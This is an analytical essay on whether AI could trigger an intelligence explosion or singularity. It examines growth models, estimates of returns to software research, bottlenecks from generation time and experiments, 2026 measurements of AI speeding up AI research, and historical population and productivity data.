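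In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (November 2026), Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. In his view, current AI could not have done it alone, and human-level AI would not have needed a guide. This is a fair description of the proof, but the amount of guidance is changing. In his announcement, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end.

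Chollet made his harshest judgement earlier, in a podcast remark reprinted in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). He said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the whole field into language models. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) His foundation's more recent assessment of Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, is much more favourable. Progress on his benchmarks has come from systems built around language models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were a detour.

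Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview that AGI was about a decade away. He named weak computer use and the lack of continual learning among the obstacles. Computer use has improved since then, but most lists of missing abilities still include continual learning. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also wants models that keep learning from experience, remember better and reason more consistently. He nevertheless expects AGI within two or three years. Since he and Karpathy largely agree about which abilities are missing, their dates must differ because they disagree about how hard those abilities are to develop.

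### Slower and faster than forecast

Critics and enthusiasts both call AI progress unpredictable, but critics often mean that it comes later than predicted, and enthusiasts that it comes sooner. Self-driving cars took much longer than many engineers had promised. The Riemann proof came much sooner than expected, and Yudkowsky notes that forecasters were still predicting 2035 a week before it. Both errors count against the claim that progress is predictable, but only progress that comes sooner than predicted could be a sign of acceleration.

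Even then, the forecaster may have been wrong without any change in the trend. Someone who ignores a steady exponential will keep being surprised by the speed of progress, even if the doubling time stays the same. The forecast in *Think Fast* is better evidence of a change of pace, because it was extrapolated from measured data and a model still passed the predicted result early. Early arrivals also make headlines, while few people report forecasts that turned out about right, so a collection of surprises overstates how often forecasts fail.

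A yes-or-no milestone can also hide gradual progress. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked, the evening before the announcement, whether such a proof was still several years away. He advised against being sure. The hypothesis says that certain numbers, the zeros of the zeta function, all lie on a particular line. Mathematicians had long known that their distance from the line is less than 1/2, and AI had already proved that it is at most 3/8. Anyone following that limit would have seen progress before the full proof, but hardly enough to predict its date.

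### Why averages stay smooth

If each of 100 tasks went from impossible to routine overnight, on dates spread evenly over ten years, the average score would rise by ten points a year in an almost straight line, although performance on no single task would improve gradually. This is the usual reply to people who cite sudden new skills as evidence against smooth progress, and it also applies to the jumps in the dispute over emergent abilities. But the argument works only if the dates are spread out. When a benchmark contains tasks of similar difficulty, as each version of ARC-AGI largely does, models master many of them at about the same time and the average jumps too.

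Grace also expected jumps in narrow trends to average out in broader ones, but noticed an exception. For a long time, rockets flew lower than other projectiles but improved faster, and when rockets overtook the others, the overall altitude record bent sharply upwards. Such a record, like the frontier of AI, follows whichever method is currently best, so it can change pace suddenly even if every method improves steadily.

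Averages are most useful for predicting roughly how capable the next generation of models will be across many tasks. They are much less useful for dating an intelligence explosion, which depends on a few particular skills. AI systems would have to be good at the work of improving AI, including the parts with no automatic grader.

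## AI systems that speed up AI research

Good's intelligence explosion requires a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. A weak loop already exists, because AI systems write much of the code that AI companies use. A weak loop makes progress somewhat faster. With a strong enough loop, progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more staff or chips, and in the simplest models a single exponent determines whether the loop is that strong.

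### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. Economists who study the loop usually assume that

dA/dt = k · A^r

Here dA/dt is the gain in A per unit of time, k sets the initial pace, and r determines how strongly the pace depends on the level already reached. (This is the formula dW/dt = W^a from Kurzweil's appendix, with different letters and a constant.) Doubling A raises the yearly gain by 41% if r is 0.5, doubles it if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. If A starts at 1, the solutions are:

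| r | A at time t | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | (1 + (1 − r)kt)^(1/(1 − r)) | Doubling time gets longer and longer |
| Exactly 1 | e^(kt) | Exponential |
| Above 1 | (1 − (r − 1)kt)^(−1/(r − 1)) | Hyperbolic, infinite at t = 1/((r − 1)k) |

Suppose that software efficiency starts out growing threefold a year, Epoch AI's central estimate, which makes k = ln 3 = 1.10.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
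|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 23 | 81 | 38,000 |
| 10 | 334 | 59,049 | no value |

With r = 1.2, A becomes infinite after 1/(0.2 × 1.10) = 4.55 years. With r = 1.1 it takes 9.1 years, and with r = 1.01 it takes 91 years. After one year, A is between 2.7 and 3.5 on all three paths in the table, well inside Epoch AI's range of 2x to 6x for the actual yearly gain. A year of data on algorithmic progress therefore could not distinguish a singularity less than five years away from growth that is gradually slowing.

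### Where r comes from

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the usual derivation of r to an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β is above zero because people find the easy ideas first. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows. Steady growth then requires more and more researchers.

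AI changes this once it can do the research itself. If C is the amount of computing power available for research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L = C · A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, r = 1 + λ − β. Extra AI labour adds λ to the exponent and harder ideas subtract β, so r is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

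Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but history contains information about their ratio. When A grows at a steady rate, the benefit from additional researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of ideas. That means λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of A, so

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of research effort

The ratio is above 1 exactly when the exponent r is above 1. A ratio of 1 means that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. Many papers use r for the ratio itself, which makes their numbers easy to confuse with the exponent.

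The ratio for the American economy as a whole is far too low for an explosion. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cites an estimate of about 0.32 by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), and Epoch AI's own replication gave 0.25. At 0.32, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only 25%.

### Estimates for software

Software is a closer comparison, and the ratio there seems to be much higher. Epoch AI got its best data from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each change improves its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. The researchers (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho) worked out how much additional computing time would have brought the same improvement and counted that as a gain in efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers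 ran on proposed changes. The resulting ratio was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could well be above 1.

They also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. For each field, they had only one average growth rate to measure progress, and they estimated research effort from the number of people publishing papers. The central estimates of the ratio were all above 1, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. For computer vision the ratio was about 1.4, meaning that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled.

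The data from two of these fields also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The loop in the equation depends on software improvements that let the same chips run more AI researchers, but the vision data measure how much computation training takes, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how many examples a system needs. Epoch AI gave the chess estimate the most weight and concluded that the evidence for an explosion driven by software alone was not strong.

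Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reached a similar position with estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability was on ratios above 1, but the ranges included values below 1, and the data on research effort and progress had serious flaws. One important flaw is that researchers also gained computing power over these years, so if some of the progress came from running more and larger experiments, crediting it all to people makes the ratio too high. The published estimates are therefore consistent with an explosion but don't show that one is likely.

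### Generation time

Even an r above 1 may not lead to a finite-time singularity. Ord replaces A^r with an arbitrary function f(A). The time A takes to reach infinity is then the integral of 1/f(A), which adds up the time needed for each small gain. This time is finite for f(A) = A^2 but infinite for f(A) = A · log A, the form Kurzweil preferred, which makes A grow as a double exponential. Among smooth curves of this kind, superexponential growth without a singularity is a narrow borderline case.

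It becomes the normal case once the model includes the time that each round takes. A company has to design, train and test a new AI model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. Suppose that A starts at 1 and each round adds A^2. If A grew continuously at a rate of A^2 per year, it would become infinite after one year. If each round takes a year, A is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after the fifth. This growth is very fast, but A remains finite at every date.

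A finite number of rounds produces a finite total gain, however much each round adds. A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a limited time, as in Chalmers's example of machines that halve the length of each design round. The rounds have to shorten quickly enough for their lengths to add up to a finite total. If they do, adding the same amount in every round is enough.

A shrinking doubling time is no substitute for a shrinking generation time. In the example with yearly rounds, A multiplies by 2, then 3, 7 and 43, so its doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at one year. Companies work on several models at once, which smooths out the steps but doesn't remove the delay. Ord gets the same result from a continuous equation in which the current pace depends on capability a fixed time earlier.

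He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new way of making chips can take decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI system can rewrite its own harness within seconds, but it soon runs out of improvements if the model inside the harness stays the same.

If the first round takes a year, each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, and each round makes AI 1.5 times as capable, then capability becomes infinite after ten years, provided rounds can keep getting shorter without limit. If no round can take less than a month, the acceleration ends after about nine years and 24 rounds. Capability then grows exponentially at about 130-fold a year, compared with 1.5-fold at the start. Ord thinks a path of this general shape is plausible, with exponential growth at human speed followed by a period of acceleration, much faster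 exponential growth and finally a plateau.

This makes it hard to recognise a singularity in advance. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and continued in that pattern forever, it would never reach infinity, even though a hyperbolic curve would be a natural fit for the early figures. Whether a singularity occurs depends on every later round, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude one. Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, which would show how much room for acceleration remains.

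The choice of scale matters less for a singularity than for superexponential growth, because if A goes to infinity on some date, so does log A. METR's time horizon is an exception. It would become infinite if a model completed every task of the kind METR tests, however long, without fail, and a model could do that without being infinitely intelligent.

Ord weakens the case for a date at which progress becomes infinite, which Kurzweil never predicted, but does much less to weaken the case for change too fast for people to follow. He points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

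### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate for long enough to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs very strong evidence, and he finds the best-known arguments for it too weak.

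Thorstad's main empirical argument is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. His most relevant example is the semiconductor industry, where research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, according to Bloom and colleagues, so keeping Moore's law going took a huge increase in research. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the difficulty is in the problems themselves.

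But ideas can become harder to find while r is still above 1. Transistor counts doubled every two years, or grew about 41% a year, while an eighteenfold increase in research over 43 years is only about 7% a year. The formula for λ/β therefore gives about 5 for chips, far above the threshold. If the number of AI researchers rose in proportion to transistor counts, they would more than make up for the falling productivity of each one. Whether it would is very uncertain, because new chips need new factories, which take years to build. Still, in Thorstad's clearest case of declining productivity, returns were not too low for an explosion.

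*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same distinction in terms of work and time. Each improvement can take more work than the last while progress still accelerates in calendar time, because more contributors work in parallel and shared methods save them from repeating what others have done. Thorstad himself notes that declining productivity describes how much a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI could supply. His argument therefore shows that β is above zero, which the newer economic models already assume, but not that β is larger than λ.

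Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computation have raised Elo ratings only linearly. Ord shows that this last comparison is weak because an Elo rating is the logarithm of the odds of winning, a more basic measure on which the gains are exponential. Thorstad has a good reply available. He asks anyone who prefers the exponential scale to explain why a higher number on it would make a system proportionally better at designing AI. Nobody has established that link for chess ratings, and it is just as uncertain for a general index.

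Thorstad's criticism is most successful against two earlier defences of the intelligence explosion. Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer although, in Chalmers's view, his abilities were only modestly above an average person's. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer.

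The philosopher Nick Bostrom derived hyperbolic growth by assuming that AI capability had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant research effort. The eighteenfold rise in chip research contradicts that assumption. But the objection to Chalmers, that rapid progress at one moment cannot establish an explosion, also implies that slow progress at one moment cannot rule one out.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

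Thorstad's remaining objections concern limits that more intelligence doesn't remove, such as energy, factories and the slowest step in a process. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, nine for thinking and programming and one for running experiments. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, the project still takes about 1.1 weeks, so research speeds up about ninefold. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the experiments would still take a week, so research would speed up only tenfold.

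Experiments are a large part of the work in deep learning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models. Most of the rest went into experiments. If additional AI researchers are of little use without chips to test ideas on, millions of them would achieve much less than the equation suggests. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experiments. They examined how companies responded when the relative prices of the two changed, but their results were inconclusive.

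Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms reduce the computation that experiments need. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Training runs would also get shorter, which would reduce the generation time.

This reply works only if algorithms keep improving without larger models to try them on. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms have improved efficiency by about 2.5x a year for the largest models but only 1.5x for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms then help until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T^2 until someone builds more data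 centers. But developers may have found methods that favour large models because they expected to build large models. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work without more computation. We therefore can't tell from the historical record how far software could advance on its own.

Uneven progress can also stop a loop that starts out strong. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computation. If AI cuts the computation for one of them by a factor of 100 but can't improve the other, the total falls by only about half. Some parts of the software also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to test and progress then slows until AI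 can help with the rest.

### Measuring the loop in 2026

Most measurements of AI's contribution to AI research come from the companies that sell the AI.

| Measurement | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimate of how much Claude speeds up their work | about 4x | Self-reported |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, from 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8x | Self-reported |
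| How often Claude made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers | 64% for Mythos Preview, 50% for 2025 models | Self-reported |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding models, over six months | 100x | Self-reported |
| Technical workers' estimates of their own productivity gain | 1.4x to 2x | METR survey of self-reports |
| AI agents' improvements to an already optimised training program | Small | METR test |

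Cunningham and colleagues collected the first five results, and the figures for code and research decisions come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The self-reported figures all suggest that AI's role is growing, but none measures the pace of research. Engineers who merge eight times as much code may not make discoveries eight times faster. The hundredfold increase in OpenAI's use of coding models may have started from a tiny share, and it measures an input to research rather than its results. People are also poor judges of their own productivity, and a 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced open-source programmers slower.

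METR's test measured an actual research result, training speed in the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, although METR considered this figure very uncertain. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the record-holding program from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each, but they made only small contributions.

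The test was hard because people had already found the easiest improvements. That makes it more relevant to an intelligence explosion, which depends on further improving systems that are already good. System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, show a similar pattern. Models beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on a well-defined optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

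Cunningham and colleagues combined the available numbers into an estimate of the loop's strength. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour or computing power, and in their model it requires

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

The return to research, λ/β, is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, because algorithmic efficiency and companies' research resources have both been growing about threefold a year. The researchers measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.7. The middle term therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point must make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus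 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%.

The actual gain per point seems to be below the threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes them four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain is about 9% per point. At the threshold, they would now be about twelve times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

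They describe the calculation as very rough, and it is easy to move the result in either direction:

- The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it applies only to human work. If labour makes up a third of research costs, total research effort rises only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.
- One recent estimate has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, less than the estimated 9%.
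- The 9% is an average over 16 points. If the entire gain had come in the last eight, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, already above the threshold.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up research considerably. At 9% per point, its strength is about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. Every 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on, for a total of 2.3%. If staff and computing power keep growing steadily, progress in algorithms would eventually settle at a constant pace, more than twice what it would be without AI's help.

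That is close to the roughly twofold speed-up that METR later estimated for Anthropic. An explosion in its early stages could also double the pace, as could faster growth in chips and staff, so the similarity does not confirm the model. Frontier companies' staff has been growing two- to threefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold, so no recent speed-up meets the condition that these inputs stay constant. Ramez Naam's figures for OpenAI's internal tasks point to a weaker effect, since the time horizon on those tasks grew slowly even though OpenAI was using much more AI in its research.

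METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, discusses it. The report lists shortages of data, chips and experiments among the reasons why an acceleration might not last, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most useful missing number is the share of research spending that goes into running AI models. That share would give a direct estimate of the middle term in the condition if combined with measurements of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of an old one. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share from any company.

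A strong loop might also accelerate progress only in the easily tested skills that AI needs to improve training algorithms. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, algorithmic efficiency can then accelerate even if economic output does not. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

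## Productivity and the long-run growth record

An intelligence explosion could begin inside a few AI companies, but a singularity in Kurzweil's sense would soon change the wider economy. The long record of human population and output shows acceleration, and researchers have fitted curves to it that put a singularity in this century. Economic statistics from recent decades show no similar acceleration.

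### The population formula of 1960

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a forecast of a finite-time singularity in *Science*. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted this formula:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The population becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. He didn't mean this literally. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he used the equation to draw attention to population growth. Still, the formula typically differed from the population estimates by only about 7% across two thousand years that included the Industrial Revolution.

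The formula came from an argument about cooperation. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, because individuals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that people can communicate, so a larger population is better at overcoming natural obstacles and grows faster. They assumed that

dN/dt = a · N^(1 + 1/k)

where a and k are constants, and the data gave k = 0.99. This has the same form as the growth equation for AI software, with r at about 2. Each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity, or 33 years from 1960 but only five or six from 2016.

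| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2005 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

(The formula's values are for the middle of each year. The last column gives rounded United Nations estimates.)

Population stayed ahead of the formula until the early 1990s. In an October 2026 essay, the economist Javier Birchenall notes that conventional projections were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s, while hyperbolic growth did better. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) summarises the essay. In 1987, *Science* published Stuart Umpleby's article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

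By then the acceleration had been over for almost twenty years. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, as David Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In 1987 the formula required growth of 2.5% a year, but the actual rate was about 1.8%. The total was still above the curve only because of its earlier lead. A chart of totals can appear to fit the formula for decades after growth has begun to slow, and a chart of AI capability could mislead in the same way.

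Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their date a standard error of 5.5 years. That number measures how precisely the data fix the date if the formula is right, and doesn't include the chance that the formula is wrong. Their equation reaches infinity for any positive k, so choosing it guaranteed a singularity. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a date around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well, so a good fit did not determine the date. Birchenall adds that someone who extended the Neolithic trend in 200 BCE would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

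The mechanism behind the equation failed. It depended on larger and more capable societies continuing to have more surviving children, but people had fewer as they became richer, and two thousand years of smooth data had shown no sign that this would happen.

### From people to output

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the idea behind the formula stronger support, using population estimates going back a million years. A larger population produces more inventions, and everyone can use the same invention at once. For most of history, better technology increased the food supply, which allowed the population to grow and produce more inventions.

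Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the rest of the world. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa, together the largest of these regions, had the most advanced technology and the densest population, while Tasmania, the smallest, ranked last in both. That is what we'd expect if more people produce more ideas.

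The mechanism doesn't have to lead to a singularity. Kremer adapted his model from one by the demographer Ronald Lee, whose equations produce only double-exponential growth.

The most elaborate extrapolation uses economic output instead of population. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fits a stochastic model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the fitted model, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy to the power 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. The model's median year for output becoming infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and its probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

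Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the steady growth of the past two centuries suggests, and considers AI the most plausible cause of a further large rise. As he points out, the tiny probability leaves out uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure. Von Foerster's 5.5 years has the same weakness.

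He also tested how well the model predicted each figure in the series. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many possible paths forward and checked where the actual figure fell among them. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so the economy grew much faster in the nineteenth century than earlier history implied. The four figures since 1990 were all low in the simulated range. On the smooth curve that ends in 2047, the world economy would have been growing by more than 6% a year in 2019 and would be growing by more than 8% now, but actual growth is about 3%.

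Hanson (2000) interprets similar data as a sequence of exponential growth modes (foraging, farming and industry), each much faster than the last. A jump in the nineteenth century followed by steady growth fits this pattern better than it fits a smooth hyperbola. Researchers face the same choice between separate exponentials and a single accelerating curve when they interpret METR's time horizons. Hanson's interpretation also allows for dramatic future growth, as he suggested that the economy might double in a matter of days in the next mode.

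The blogger Scott Alexander connects the failed population forecast to AI in *1960* (Alexander, 2019). He argues that slower population growth broke the loop, because richer societies stopped turning their wealth into more people and hence more researchers, and that AI might repair it by turning money into researchers directly. This is a good reason not to dismiss the old acceleration, but it makes the forecast depend on how well AI can do research, which the ten thousand years of data don't measure. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* adds that periods of slow growth tend to persist, and guesses that the past forty years of relative stagnation should delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40 years.

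### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2017) defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year and asked what the economy would look like as it approached one, rather than extending a curve. Faster computers alone don't bring about a singularity, because people also need physical goods such as food, and production also needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily computers can replace those other inputs.

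Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. In the simplest version of the model, with only two inputs,

capital's income / labour's income = c · (K/L)^((ε − 1)/ε)

K is the stock of information capital, adjusted for its improving performance, L is labour and c is a constant. If capital initially receives 40% of income and K/L rises tenfold, capital's share rises to about 51% when ε is 1.25 and falls to about 27% when ε is 0.8. It falls in the second case because computers become so plentiful that labour, the scarce input, earns most of the income.

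With ε above 1, production depends more and more on an input that the economy can produce in unlimited amounts, so growth accelerates even if technology improves at a constant rate. Nordhaus simulated an economy with ε at 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year. Growth stayed ordinary for decades, then became extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages were growing by 200% a year in year 80, although workers' share of income fell towards zero.

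He then compared the theory with American data up to about 2015.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (ε above 1) | Ambiguous: ε is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rises | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was about 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, by about 0.5 points a year since 2000; at that pace it reaches 80% around 2100 |
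| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio fell slowly |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but it would need more than a century to dominate |
| Industries that use computers show hidden productivity gains | No broad gains |

The last test addresses the complaint that statisticians overlook the benefits of digital technology. If computers were improving faster than the statistics show, the industries that use them should have unexplained productivity gains.

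Nordhaus also tested whether consumers might speed up growth by shifting their spending towards goods that are rapidly getting cheaper. Among 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, those with the fastest price declines lost a little of their share of spending, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1% a year.

The dates in the table are less informative than the directions. Nordhaus extended capital's share as a straight line, but under his own theory it should rise slowly at first. With a share of 40%, ε at 1.25 and effective capital per worker growing 15% a year, the formula gives an initial rise of only about 0.7 points a year. The observed rise of 0.5 points is not far below that, so it could be an early stage of the process he simulated. It could also have nothing to do with computers, since some economists attribute much of it to housing and measurement errors.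 Productivity is a more direct test, and its result was clearly negative.

His data end before language models existed, but growth in the following years didn't change the pattern. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that between 2002 and 2024 American growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic. Kurzweil himself acknowledged "a productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

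Investment has changed much more. Nordhaus found that computers' share of the capital stock had been falling, but the boom in AI chips points towards his fifth condition. Even so, the $240 billion a year that buyers were spending on these chips by late 2025 is only about 0.2% of world output, and it doesn't measure how much companies gain from AI.

### AI at work

If AI raises productivity anywhere, programming should be among the first places, since its results are easy to check and programmers adopted AI early. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

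METR repeated the experiment later that year with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these figures understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks where they most wanted its help. The change between the trials is probably real, but as AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it for comparison.

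Programmers can also finish tasks sooner without producing much more software that people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of that extra activity may be useful, such as better testing. But the gain shrinks from coding to releases to downloads, which is a reason to distrust the amount of code written as a measure of progress.

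AI use is spreading through the economy at a moderate pace. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same Census Bureau question. That is about half a percentage point a month, while the length of tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every few months.

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November, which Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #195*, should make its figures easier to check.

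These numbers are compatible with ordinary economic growth because AI revenue started from almost nothing. Together the two companies take in about $135 billion a year, roughly 0.1% of world output. Even if customers gained five dollars for every dollar they paid, the benefit would be about 0.6% of world output spread over several years, which is too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations. Three more years of tripling would bring revenue to about 3% of present world output, large enough that the effect on growth would be hard to miss.

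### Slow tasks and slow adoption

The economist John Quiggin thinks that rapid progress in computing is weak evidence of rapid progress in the rest of the economy. In October 2026, *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, because he found that it already covered the current debate about AI and growth. In the review, he noted that his copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a steamship would have needed in his great-grandfather's day, while anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes. Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and he saw nothing in recent biotechnology to compare with penicillin or the Pill.

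The remark about medicine is now dated, since mRNA vaccines and the new weight-loss drugs are arguably exceptions. His broader observation still agrees with Nordhaus's figures, in which a few fast-improving industries had not raised economy-wide growth.

Slow tasks limit output in the same way slow experiments limit AI research. Suppose production needs many tasks in fixed proportions, AI does a share s of the work at no cost, and people move to the remaining tasks. Output can then rise by at most a factor of 1/(1 − s), so automating half of all work at most doubles output. Growth of 20% a year for twenty years is a 38-fold increase, which would require AI to take over more than 97% of all work.

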